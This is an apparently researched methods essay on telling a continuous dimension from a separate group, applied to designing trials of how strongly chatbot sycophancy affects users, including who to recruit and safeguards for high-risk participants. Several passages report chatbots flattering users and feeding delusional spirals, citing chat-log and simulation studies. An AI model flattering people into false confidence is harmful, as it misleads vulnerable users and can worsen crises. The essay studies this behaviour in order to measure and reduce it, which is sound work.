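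Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, advise researchers to run several procedures and check whether the results agree, because each procedure can be misleading in a different way. They do not consider a single test, or conflicting tests, compelling support for either structure.

### Simulated comparison data and the CCFI

Researchers used to judge the curves by eye, comparing them with textbook examples made from ideal, bell-shaped data, but real data rarely have that shape. When a dimension is strongly skewed, its MAMBAC curve can rise at the right-hand end, much as it would if there were a small taxon. Ruscio, Ruscio and Keane (2004), in *Using Taxometric Analysis to Distinguish a Small Latent Taxon*, reexamined involuntary defeat syndrome, a proposed depressive syndrome for which the evidence had pointed to a small taxon. Once they allowed for the skew of the questionnaire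 items, the results fitted a dimension better than a taxon.

Loose methods seem to have produced many false reports of separate categories. According to Ruscio, researchers originally reported a category in 39% of the taxometric findings covered by one review. After adjusting for factors such as the age and quality of the studies, the reviewers estimated the true figure at 14%.

The remedy is to simulate each structure in data that resemble the real data. The researcher creates one artificial population with two groups and another that varies along a continuous dimension (Wang and Ruscio, 2017). Both match the real data in sample size, number of indicators, distributions and correlations, so only the underlying structure differs. The researcher then draws many samples from each population (Kliem and colleagues drew 100), runs the same procedures on them and averages the resulting curves.

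The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) measures which average curve the real one is closer to:

CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitCat)

FitDim and FitCat are distances, so a smaller number means a better fit. The researcher calculates FitDim by taking the gap between the real curve and the dimensional curve at each point, squaring the gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root. FitCat is the same calculation for the categorical curve. If FitDim is 0.02 and FitCat is 0.08, the CCFI is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.20, which favours a dimension. A CCFI of 0.5 means the real curve is equally far from both simulated curves.

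Stamovlasis and colleagues and *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* both treat CCFI values from 0.4 to 0.6 as ambiguous. Using a narrower band of 0.45 to 0.55, Frazier and colleagues found strong support for a category in nine of their ten sets of autism indicators. With the wider band, only six would count as categorical and the other four would be ambiguous, including the clinicians' item scores, which had an average CCFI of 0.553.

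In a large simulation study that Kliem and colleagues cite, averaging the CCFIs from the three procedures and splitting at 0.5 identified the right structure 98% of the time. Real data may be messier, though, and a CCFI of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance that there is a taxon. The index also compares only two possibilities. If the population contained three groups, the calculation would still give a number between 0 and 1, and taxometric procedures can't detect more than two groups.

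To simulate a taxon, researchers have to decide how large to make it. They used to estimate one base rate from the data, but *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses* (Ruscio, Carney and colleagues, 2017) introduced CCFI profiles, which repeat the analysis for a series of base rates. The CCFI should be highest near the taxon's true size if there is one, and should change little with the assumed size if there isn't. In *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, for example, the MAMBAC index was 0.23 at first and 0.26 with an assumed taxon of 7%. The base rates in Kliem and colleagues' profiles run from 2.5% to 97.5%, so a taxon of 1% would be smaller than any they simulated.

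### When the group is rare

A rare taxon is hard to find because a sample may contain too few of its members. In a sample of 800, a 1% taxon would have about eight members, so its boundary would lie about eight people from the top of the sorted list.

Averages of a handful of people are unreliable, so MAMBAC makes its first and last cuts some distance from the ends, say 25 people. Suppose a sample of 800 contains a taxon of eight. Even if the input indicator sorts everyone perfectly, the highest cut will have eight members and 17 non-members above it, and the difference there will be only about a third (8/25) of the true difference between the groups. The curve rises towards the right but never reaches its peak, so it looks much like the curve for a skewed dimension. In a sample of 8,000, a taxon that was still 1% of the total would have 80 members. The boundary would then lie well inside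 the range of the cuts, and the curve could peak there and come down again.

MAXEIG has the same difficulty. The peak should occur in a window where half the people are members, so that p(1 − p) is 0.25. With 50 windows that overlap by 90%, each window in a sample of 800 holds about 136 people. At most 6% of those in the top window could be members, which limits p(1 − p) to about 0.06. In a sample of 8,000, a window of 136 people could be half members.

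Researchers can check for a small taxon by repeating MAXEIG with more and narrower windows, a method called the inchworm consistency test. As the windows shrink, a peak should emerge if there is a taxon at the top, but not if there is only a skewed dimension. The test works only if each window contains enough people for a stable estimate.

A low base rate alone does not necessarily prevent researchers from detecting a taxon. Ruscio and Marcus (2007), in *Detecting Small Taxa Using Simulated Comparison Data*, reanalysed data sets that other researchers had used to argue that comparison data might miss small taxa, and found that the comparison data correctly indicated a taxon even when its base rate was very low.

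To include about 50 members of a taxon that makes up 1% of the population, a sycophancy study would need about 5,000 randomly chosen participants, or 240,000 conversations at 48 per person. Recruiting extra people from clinics would be cheaper, but mixing the two samples could create a false boundary (artificial admixture). If a study of 800 people found a clearly dimensional CCFI, that would be good evidence against a taxon of 20% but almost no evidence against a taxon of 1%.

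### Why profile and cluster analyses find groups anyway

Most studies of AI users have used latent profile analysis or cluster analysis instead. Both methods will sort people into groups even when those people differ only by degree.

In latent profile analysis, the researcher specifies a number of profiles, and a program looks for the set of profiles that best reproduces the data. The simplest version assumes that, within each profile, scores follow a bell curve and the indicators are unrelated. The researcher fits models with one profile, two profiles and so on, then compares them, often using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra complexity. A lower BIC is better.

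Even in a population with no groups, two indicators can correlate at 0.5 because both reflect the same dimension. The one-profile model can't reproduce this correlation, since it assumes that indicators within a profile are unrelated. But by the earlier formula, two equally large profiles that are 1.41 SDs apart on each indicator produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.41 = 0.5. In a reasonably large sample, the two-profile model will therefore have a better BIC, with a "high" and a "low" profile, although neither group exists in the population. A third and fourth profile can approximate the dimension more closely.

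Skewed scores can also make a vulnerable subgroup appear where none exists. A bell curve is symmetrical, so one bell curve can't reproduce scores that pile up near zero and trail off to the right. A large profile near zero and a small one further up will fit better, and the small one will look like a vulnerable subgroup. The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran demonstrated this problem in *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models* (2003), using a related model that sorts people by how they change over time. When data from a single population didn't follow a bell curve, models with more than one class could still appear to be the best.

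Cluster analysis requires even less of the data. In k-means, a common version, the researcher chooses a number k, and the program finds k centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. If k is three and the data are heights, it will sort any crowd into short, medium and tall people. *Detecting latent taxa* (Cleland, Rothschild and Haslam, 2000) tested several methods on artificial data with and without a taxon. Cluster analysis (a different version from k-means) did clearly worse than either taxometric procedures or a latent variable mixture model, a type of model that includes latent profile analysis. So mixture models can be useful for finding taxa, but after choosing the best number of profiles, the researcher also has to check that they fit the data better than a model with a dimension and no groups.

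Factor mixture models allow that comparison because they can include both groups and a dimension. People may belong to different groups and also vary in severity within each group, as sickle-cell patients do. A researcher can compare three models: a dimension alone, groups alone, and groups with a dimension inside them. Unlike taxometric procedures, factor mixture models can handle more than two groups. But they have many parameters, and they can produce wrong results if the researcher misjudges how indicators are related within the groups. They also usually assume bell curves, so skewed data remain a problem.

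Stamovlasis and colleagues ran both kinds of analysis on three sets of data about how children understand science. Latent class analysis, the counterpart of latent profile analysis for categorical answers, divided the children into two classes in one set and three in each of the others. The average CCFIs were 0.54, 0.41 and 0.37. The first two are ambiguous, and the third somewhat favours a dimension. The latent class results alone gave no reason to doubt the classes.

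### Published profiles of AI users

At least five studies have used these methods to describe how people differ in their use of AI:

- Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026), in *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them*, found two profiles among 526 people in the UK. "Dependence-oriented" users were more accepting of language models, relied on them more as companions, and were more depressed and anxious than "independence-oriented" users.
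- Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Identifying Generative AI Use Profiles Among College Students Using Latent Profile Analysis*, found four profiles among 5,748 Chinese students. They called 15% of the students "problematic-dependent". These students used AI the most, often to escape from their problems, and had the lowest AI literacy.
- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, found four profiles among 1,872 students, of whom they called 14.6% "high-risk dysregulated".
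- *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026) divided 42,772 Czech adolescents into groups with high, moderate and low self-esteem, then compared their use of AI.
- Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, used k-means to divide 404 users of companion chatbots into seven clusters.

The 15% in Shi and colleagues' study is the size of one profile in a model. The model would probably have found several profiles whether or not the data contained a separate group, so the 15% is not a reliable estimate of how many people are vulnerable to AI.

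The three profiles in the Czech study look most like sections of a single dimension. Adolescents in the high group had the highest self-esteem at home, at school and with friends, and those in the low group had the lowest in all three. The BIC kept improving up to six profiles, the most the researchers tried, and the extra profiles mostly subdivided the middle of the range. The three-profile model had an entropy of only 0.514, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how clearly the model assigns people to profiles, so many adolescents fitted more than one profile fairly well.

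The share of adolescents who had talked to a chatbot as a friend also rose as self-esteem fell, from 25% in the high self-esteem group to 43% in the low group, with the moderate group in between. The study describes a gradient of self-esteem, though it also says that latent profile analysis identifies "qualitatively different subgroups".

High entropy means that a model assigns people to groups with little ambiguity, but it doesn't prove that the groups are real. For example, people can be sorted into height bands with almost no mistakes, even though the bands are arbitrary. Entropy was 0.81 in Shi and colleagues' study and 0.891 in Zhang and colleagues'.

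Liu and colleagues' clusters are less distinct. They chose seven clusters partly because the groups were distinctive and easy to interpret. A silhouette score measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.04, so the typical person was about as close to another cluster as to their own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge some overlap and call the clusters exploratory.

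### Differences in level and differences in pattern

When profiles differ only in level, one group scores higher than another on every indicator by about the same amount. This is the result to expect when a model divides a single dimension into groups. Profiles with different patterns cross because one group scores higher on some indicators and lower on others.

Zhang and colleagues published enough detail to check for a separate group. The table shows how many SDs each profile's average lies above or below the average of the whole sample.

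| Profile | Problematic AI use | Academic anxiety | Sleep problems | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk (39.9%) | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Anxiety-prone (25.7%) | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Sleep-disrupted (19.8%) | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| High-risk (14.6%) | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.3 |

Subtracting each row's average from its four numbers separates level from pattern. The low-risk profile averages −0.8 and the high-risk profile averages +1.2. In both, almost nothing remains after the subtraction, so they differ from each other almost entirely in level. In the two middle profiles, differences of about half an SD remain. Anxiety-prone students are more anxious and sleep better than their overall level would suggest, while sleep-disrupted students show the reverse.

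Two continuous dimensions can produce that crossing, though one can't. Academic anxiety and sleep problems correlated at only 0.41, so many students had more of one than the other. A model that splits the middle of the range into two profiles may well separate students by which problem they have more of. People vary continuously in height and weight, for example, and a program could sort them into "tall and thin" and "short and heavy" without discovering two kinds of people. Crossed profiles are therefore evidence for more than one dimension, but establishing a taxon requires further evidence.

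In Liu and colleagues' study, "fulfilled dependent users" and "lonely moderate users" both scored high on problematic use, but the fulfilled users were less lonely than average and the others were very lonely. The difference is useful to know because a safeguard based on problematic use alone would treat them alike. But the contrast can arise without distinct groups, as long as loneliness and problematic use are partly separate traits.

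Shi and colleagues' profiles also rank differently on different measures. "Rational-instrumental" students used AI mainly as a tool and had high AI literacy, while "light-exploratory" students used it little. These differences could come from two dimensions, how much students use AI and what they use it for.

### What would validate a profile

Studies often support their profiles by showing that the groups differ significantly. But a significant difference is inevitable if the comparison uses the variables that formed the groups. For example, tall people will be significantly taller than short people wherever one draws the line. Liu and colleagues' tests have this weakness because they compared the clusters on loneliness, problematic use and time spent with chatbots, which had helped form the clusters.

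Comparisons on outside variables are better, but they don't distinguish groups from a dimension either. Rahman and colleagues found more depression and anxiety among dependence-oriented users, which would also happen if distress rose steadily with dependence. The differences can also be small. In Shi and colleagues' study, students' profiles accounted for only about 7% of the variation in depression.

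Shi and colleagues also trained a machine-learning classifier to predict students' profiles from other measures, such as personality, depression and smartphone addiction. It was right 81% of the time, which they took as support for the profiles. But accurate prediction doesn't show that a group is separate. A classifier could also learn to pick out the tallest 15% of people from their shoe size and weight, even though height varies continuously. The high accuracy is also surprising because the profiles accounted for at most 8% of the variation in any outside measure for which they reported this figure.

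A more demanding test is to predict an outcome, such as later distress, from the original scores, allowing for curved relationships, and then check whether adding profile membership improves the prediction. If there is a real boundary, people just above it should do worse than their scores alone would predict. If membership adds nothing, the profile is just a convenient label for a range of scores. The same profiles should also reappear in a new sample, and people should mostly stay in the same profile from month to month unless their circumstances change.

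A taxometric analysis would be another check. All five studies used latent profile or cluster analysis, so it is still unknown whether people who depend on AI form a separate group, or taxon. Shi and colleagues already have some of the data needed to test this, including eight indicators of AI use for thousands of students. Their problematic-dependent profile contains 862 students, so a taxon of about that size would have plenty of members. Their sample is less suited to finding a small group predisposed to psychosis, because they excluded students who were in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication.

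Confirming that dependent users form a taxon would not show that susceptible users do. The five studies measured traits, habits, attitudes and distress, but none varied how sycophantic a chatbot was. To test whether a profile is linked to susceptibility, researchers would need to have people inside and outside it use both flattering and neutral chatbots, then compare their slopes. If the problematic-dependent students had an average slope of 2 points and everyone else had a slope near zero, with few people in between, the profile would have identified a separate group of susceptible users. If slopes rose gradually with dependence scores, the 15% of students in that profile would be the top of a continuous range.

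## Choosing whom to recruit for a sycophancy study

Taxometric analyses and slope comparisons both depend on who is in the sample, and each recruitment method can settle some questions but not others.

### What a random sample misses

A random sample of 800 people would contain about eight members of a vulnerable subgroup that made up 1% of the population. If the subgroup made up only 0.1%, the sample would contain 0.8 members on average, and about 45% of such samples would contain none.

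Suppose flattery shifts everyone in the vulnerable subgroup by two points on a seven-point scale and has no effect on anyone else. If 1% of people are in the subgroup, the average shift is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 points. Suppose also that half of a trial's participants talk to a flattering chatbot and half to a neutral one, and that answers have an SD of 1.5. The last column of the table shows how many participants the trial would need for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant average shift.

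| Share of the population in the group | Members in a sample of 800 | Average shift (points) | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.002 | 17.6 million |
| 1% | 8 | 0.02 | 176,000 |
| 5% | 40 | 0.10 | 7,100 |

The absence of an average effect therefore can't rule out a rare vulnerable group, but a large average effect can refute the claim that only a rare group responds to this kind of flattery. Nobody can move more than six points on a scale from 1 to 7, so 1% of people can raise the average by at most 0.06. If the true average effect is half a point, at least one person in twelve must have moved.

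Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend this kind of calculation before any study. Researchers start with a plausible effect for someone on whom the treatment works, then estimate how much the effect varies and what share of people will show none. As a default for medicine and social science, Gelman and colleagues suggest assuming that half of people show no effect and the rest average half the plausible effect, which makes the overall average a quarter of it. They tried versions of the method on three researchers, who could easily describe the people with the largest and smallest effects but struggled to say who would fall in between. The two hypotheses about sycophancy differ most in that middle range, so it would be worth writing down a distribution of effects for each before choosing a sample size.

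A small pilot study is a poor guide to how many people to recruit. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, a 200-person pilot suggests that a treatment raises survival by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true effect is 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many people as the pilot result implies.

### Online panels

Many sycophancy trials have recruited crowdworkers, people who take paid studies online. Researchers can get thousands of answers from them within days. A crowdworker study can measure the average effect of mild flattery and how much slopes vary among people who join panels. But it can't establish how common steep slopes are in the population, because nobody knows how likely each person was to join. Panels also mostly miss people who are in hospital, lack internet access or are too unwell to do paid tasks.

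Some people who do take part give false answers. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said they were. Pew suggests that some people may misreport who they are to get past screening questions and receive the reward.

False answers distort the results most when the group is rare. Suppose 8 people in a sample of 800 have a history of psychosis, and another 20 claim one without reading the question. If flattery shifts the 8 by two points and the 20 not at all, the average shift among all 28 is only 0.57 points. The researcher might conclude that people with a history of psychosis are mildly susceptible, when the 8 who really have one are highly susceptible.

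Removing bogus respondents is difficult. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that one, matching people to voter records, increased error by removing valid respondents. A sycophancy study could at least hide which answers qualify someone for the next stage and ask the key questions again a few weeks later.

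### Probability samples

In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so they know each person's chance of selection. This is the best way to estimate how common something is, but the sample will include few people from rare groups. NHS England's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey 2023/4* began with 6,912 interviews, and NHS England's *Psychotic disorder* estimates that 0.4% of adults had a psychotic disorder in the past year, which is about 28 people in a sample of that size. The analysts had to combine three national surveys, conducted over about 17 years, to get enough cases.

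Those figures cover adults in private households, so they may miss someone who is in a psychiatric ward after a chatbot conversation helped push them into a crisis. *Impact of insurance type on outpatient mental health treatment of US adults* describes an American survey meant to fill this gap, which added a national sample of prisons and convenience samples from psychiatric hospitals and homeless shelters. Its household sample had a weighted response rate of only 17.4%, so even a carefully drawn sample can end up consisting mostly of people who are willing to take part.

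### Clinical samples

A clinic can supply as many high-risk participants as a study needs, and its staff can watch over them. Researchers can give patients and a comparison group the same two chatbots to test whether sycophancy affects the patients more on average. But they can't tell from this whether a boundary separates patients from everyone else, because people with milder problems rarely attend the clinic. Patients also differ from the general population in other ways, such as taking antipsychotic medication, that might make them more or less susceptible.

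Researchers often avoid the problem of medication by studying people with high schizotypy instead. Neill (2014), in *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples*, notes that most such studies recruit students aged 18 to 24, although some schizotypal features become less common with age and others more common. Relatives of people with psychosis also tend to have higher schizotypy scores. Neill recommends reporting how many participants have a relative with psychosis or a history of trauma, or analysing these participants separately.

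To find high scorers outside universities, Neill suggests approaching artists and musicians, who often score higher. That would work for a study of high scorers alone, but combining the artists with a sample of ordinary adults would risk creating the same false boundary as adding patients.

### Artificial admixture

This problem is common in taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 articles reporting 85 taxometric analyses. Of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected admixture, 20 (64.5%) found a taxon, compared with only 8 (14.8%) of the 54 in which admixture was probably absent.

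*Probing the overarching continuum theory* (Deserno, Bathelt and colleagues, 2022) analysed one such sample, of 231 children with ADHD, 77 with autism and 126 with neither diagnosis. ADHD therefore made up 53% of the sample and autism 18%, compared with the population rates it reports of 5–7% and around 2%. The results were dimensional for ADHD but mostly categorical for autism. Toffalini and colleagues also found admixture in the study by Frazier and colleagues that had strongly favoured a category in nine of ten sets of autism indicators.

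Admixture may not explain the whole gap between 64.5% and 14.8%. Every study of whether autism itself is a taxon had some admixture, while most of those on ADHD had none, so part of the gap could arise because autism is more categorical than ADHD. The 85 analyses are also far from independent, since one article contributed 22 of them. Admixture does not always produce a taxon, and one ADHD study found a dimension even though its sample mixed clinical and non-clinical participants.

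To isolate the effect of admixture, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a purely dimensional trait. Three indicators reflected the trait closely, with some random noise, and the top 1% of people received a diagnosis. The researchers drew 1,000 people from this simulated population, about ten of whom would have a diagnosis, and added 1,000 more diagnosed people. They repeated this 1,000 times. The CCFI, an index that runs from 0 for a dimension to 1 for a category, had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, so every sample strongly suggested a category that did not exist.

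When Toffalini and colleagues instead drew all 2,000 people at random from the same population, the median CCFI fell to 0.47, with 95% of values between 0.40 and 0.58. Values from 0.4 to 0.6 are usually considered ambiguous, so even a sample with no admixture would have been inconclusive nearly every time. Toffalini and colleagues think this was probably because the indicators correlated too strongly within groups (about 0.60 among undiagnosed people, twice the recommended maximum). They add that this may be hard to avoid if the trait is dimensional, since indicators that separate high and low scorers well are bound to correlate with one another.

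A flexible mixture model, which allows indicators to correlate within groups, did not protect against admixture. In Toffalini and colleagues' study, it consistently yielded two groups in the merged samples and one in the samples without admixture.

The same thing could happen in research on chatbots. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 ordinary users and 1,000 people who have had AI-related delusions, give them all the same questionnaires and obtain a CCFI of 0.88. Susceptibility that is purely graded could produce that result, because the sample would leave out most of the people between the two extremes. Measuring slopes instead of questionnaire scores would not fix this.

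People with AI-related delusions also differ in how much they use chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong, an average of more than 20,000 per person. These people would probably form a cluster distinct from typical users on hours of use alone, even if they were no more susceptible to sycophancy.

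Researchers can still compare cases with ordinary users to learn which traits are more common in the cases. But the test for a taxon should use only a sample that represents the population. Researchers can then check where the cases fall on the same scales. A continuum is more plausible if many ordinary users score between the average user and the cases, with no sparse stretch in between.

### Extreme groups

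In an extreme-groups design, researchers screen many people on some trait and test only the highest and lowest scorers. The psychologist Alfred Binet used it in 1900 to compare the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, confirm that the design makes efficient use of the people tested. By their formula, 400 people from the top and bottom quarters of a trait are as useful for detecting a straight-line relationship as about 740 people chosen at random. The benefit exists only if researchers select people before testing them, because testing everyone and then discarding the middle scorers wastes data.

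Recruiting only people with extreme scores on a trait exaggerates correlations. If need for approval correlates at 0.30 with susceptibility in the whole population, the correlation will be about 0.39 in a sample combining the top and bottom quarters on need for approval. Preacher (2015) points out that the regression slope, the number of points by which the outcome rises for each point on the trait, stays unbiased. A study of extreme groups should therefore report the slope instead of the correlation.

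Leaving out people with middling scores is a more serious drawback for telling a dimension from a taxon. The top quarter will have steeper slopes than the bottom quarter whether susceptibility rises steadily with need for approval or jumps at some point in between. Preacher and colleagues warn that researchers who use extreme groups often assume that two natural types exist, though the design gives them no way to check.

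Quarters are also too broad to isolate a rare group. Even if every member of a 1% taxon scored in the top quarter, members would make up only 4% of that quarter. If members had a slope of two points and everyone else had a slope of zero, the top quarter's average slope would be 0.08 points.

### The cost of cutting a scale in two

Researchers who test people across the whole range often divide them into "high" and "low" groups afterwards. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, explain what this costs. If the trait and the outcome both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship,

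correlation after the cut = original correlation × h / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of people in the high group, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. If the cut puts 28% of people in the high group, h is 0.337 and √(0.28 × 0.72) is 0.449, so the multiplier is 0.75. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.30. This reduces statistical power about as much as discarding 44% of the participants would.

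| Share in the high group | A correlation of 0.40 becomes | Equivalent loss of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 36% |
| 28% | 0.30 | 44% |
| 15% | 0.26 | 57% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 78% |
| 1% | 0.11 | 93% |

The loss occurs because a cut treats everyone on the same side as identical. Someone just above the line is treated the same as the highest scorer in the sample, and as completely different from someone just below it. The more extreme the cut, the more people are grouped together in the low group.

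Splitting a continuous variable into groups can also create false findings. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* describes simulations by Bissonnette and colleagues in which splitting a moderator often produced statistically significant interactions where none existed. The correlation in a sample can also rise by chance after a split. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.10, this happened in 41% of them. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and keeps the one that works best is therefore likely to find a vulnerable group that won't reappear in the next sample.

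Keeping the full scores loses no information, and anyone can apply a cut-off later. The most common defence of splitting scores into two groups is that two real groups exist. If they do, and the cut-off falls at the boundary between them, splitting can discard more noise than information. But a researcher who doesn't yet know whether the groups exist can't assume that they do.

### Why moderators need larger samples

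A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect, and statisticians call the change an interaction. Suppose flattery adds 1.25 points for people with a high need for approval and 0.75 points for an equally large group with a low need. The average effect is 1 point, and the interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.5 points.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives two reasons why the interaction is harder to estimate. First, each group contains only half of the participants, and subtracting one uncertain effect from another combines their errors, so the interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. Second, the interaction in this example is half as large as the average effect. It is therefore a quarter as large relative to its standard error, and because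 precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people. If answers have an SD of 1.5, about 70 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but the same chance of detecting the interaction requires about 1,130.

The multiplier depends on how the effect differs between groups. According to the post, it falls to 4 if one group's effect is three times the other's, and to 1 if one group shows no effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives an example between these two patterns. If detecting an effect takes 100 people, showing that a moderator reduces that effect by 70% takes 800.

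A taxon with a nearly immune majority fits the pattern with a multiplier of 1, but that multiplier assumes the two groups are equally large. When one group is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from its few members. If the slope is two points for members and zero for everyone else, the sample needs roughly 18 members, which means recruiting about 1,800 people at random if 1% of the population belongs to the group. That is still about a hundredth of the 176,000 needed to detect the average effect. The smaller sample is enough only if researchers can identify the members, so finding a good marker of vulnerability would help far more than enlarging the sample.

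Most trials are only large enough to detect an average effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large. A non-significant moderator is therefore weak evidence that everyone is equally susceptible, and a significant one from a small trial probably exaggerates the difference.

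The right way to test whether flattery affects lonely participants more than others is to compare the two effects directly. A common mistake is to test each group separately and infer a difference when only the lonely group shows a significant effect. The two effects may still be nearly the same size. Data Colada lists this inference among the reasons so many interaction studies appear to succeed.

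Measuring each person repeatedly reduces the number of people needed, but not the number of conversations. Suppose that susceptibility rises by 0.25 points for each SD of need for approval. Detecting this takes about 1,130 people with one answer per person. With eight answers per chatbot from each person, and the noise assumed earlier, about 100 people would be enough, but they would have about 1,600 conversations in total. Repeated measurement is worthwhile when suitable participants are scarce, as high scorers are.

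### Screening many people and testing some

A two-stage design includes more high scorers without excluding people with middling scores. Researchers give a short questionnaire to a large sample, then invite all of the high scorers and a random fraction of everyone else to the full study. Because they chose the fractions, they can weight the results to represent the population.

*Help-seeking behaviors among Chinese people with mental disorders* describes the Tianjin Mental Health Survey, which screened 11,748 adults. The researchers selected everyone at high risk, 45.7% of those at moderate risk and 11.5% of those at low risk for a clinical interview. Each low-risk person interviewed therefore represents about 8.7 people, each moderate-risk person 2.2 and each high-risk person one.

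If the same people took part in a sycophancy study, the weights would matter a great deal. Suppose the average slope is 1 point in the high-risk group, 0.5 in the moderate group and 0.2 in the low-risk group. The unweighted average among those selected would be 0.75 and the weighted average 0.45, because low-risk people make up over half of the population but only 17% of those selected.

Two-stage studies depend on participants returning for the second stage. In England's 2007 psychiatric survey, according to *Sexual minority status and symptoms of psychosis*, 313 of 7,403 people met a screening criterion for psychosis, but only 190 of them (61%) completed the second interview. If the most suspicious or distressed people are the most likely to drop out, weights based on the original sampling fractions won't correct for their absence.

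The screening questionnaire may also miss people. The English analysis assumed that nobody who screened negative for psychosis had it. The Australian survey in *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* interviewed 1,825 people who had screened positive and 164 who had screened negative, so the researchers could estimate how many cases the screen had missed. A sycophancy study has even more reason to test low scorers, because nobody has shown that any questionnaire predicts who has a steep slope.

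Oversampling high scorers is a mild form of admixture, since it fills the sample with people from one end of the range. Weights correct averages and percentages, but standard taxometric procedures don't use them. Researchers could redraw a sample in proportion to the weights to restore the shape of the population, but a 1% taxon would then shrink back to 1% of the sample. A better approach is to create the comparison data by applying the study's screening and selection rules to both simulated populations. Researchers should first confirm that this can tell the two structures apart, which they could do by adapting Toffalini and colleagues' published simulation code.

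### Studying high-risk people without harming them

Ethical limits and scientific needs conflict most sharply over recruiting the most susceptible people. A cautious trial might exclude anyone with a history of psychosis. If the proposed taxon consists of people predisposed to psychosis, that would exclude many of its members, and the trial couldn't test whether the taxon exists. Safeguards for high-risk users would then be based on data from other people.

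Researchers can do some studies without exposing anyone new to a sycophantic chatbot. Logs of past conversations, such as those of the 19 people with delusional spirals, show what happened in severe cases, but not what the same people would have done with a less flattering chatbot. Simulated users can help fill that gap. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) modelled a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make this user dangerously confident in a false belief. A spiral therefore doesn't logically require a predisposition to psychosis. But simulated users have whatever susceptibility the programmer gives them, so they can't show how susceptibility is distributed among real people.

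A trial that needs high-risk participants can reduce sycophancy instead of adding it. Researchers would randomly switch participants between the chatbot they already use and a less sycophantic version, so nobody would receive more flattery than usual. The drawback is that the two chatbots would differ less in sycophancy. If the difference is half as large, measuring slopes equally well takes four times as many answers.

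Researchers can have participants discuss everyday disagreements and minor plans, and use a filter to end any conversation that turns to persecution, special missions or stopping medication. Sessions can be short, spaced out and held in the daytime, when a clinician is available. As in early drug trials, researchers can begin with low-risk people and mild flattery, and move on to higher-risk people only after an independent board has reviewed the results. People who are acutely unwell should not take part, and the protocol should state in advance which changes in sleep, mood or beliefs would end someone's participation.

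Informed consent is harder than usual because warning participants about flattery could change how they respond to it. Researchers could tell participants that some of the chatbots may be biased, without saying which ones or how, and explain fully at the end. They should not count this warning as protection, because telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not eliminate the spirals in simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

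### A design that works under both hypotheses

A study could begin by screening 10,000 adults from a probability sample. The questionnaire would cover several possible markers, such as psychosis proneness, need for approval and loneliness, and combine them into one continuous risk score. The researchers would then invite:

- all 500 people in the top 5%
- 500 of the 1,500 people in the next 15%
- 500 of the 8,000 people in the remaining 80%

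If 61% of those invited took part, as in the English survey, the study would have 915 participants. If there is a 1% taxon and the score places 80 of its 100 members in the top band, 12 in the middle and 8 in the bottom, about 50 members would take part, compared with nine in a random sample of 915. If the score were unrelated to membership, only about nine members would take part, as in a random sample.

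Each participant would have the 48 conversations that the taxometric analysis needs, divided among three outcomes. To limit the risk, everyone would switch between an ordinary commercial chatbot and a less sycophantic version. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading would score the transcripts on the Social Sycophancy Scale to check that the two differed. Topics should be balanced between the two versions, because Rehani and colleagues found that readers rated chatbots as somewhat more sycophantic in personal conversations than in moral ones. The gap in uncritical agreement between their flattering and challenging chatbots was also wider in moral conversations.

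The weighted average slope would measure how much sycophancy affects the population as a whole. If it were clearly larger than a 1% group could produce alone, the claim that everyone else is nearly immune would be wrong, whether or not there is a taxon.

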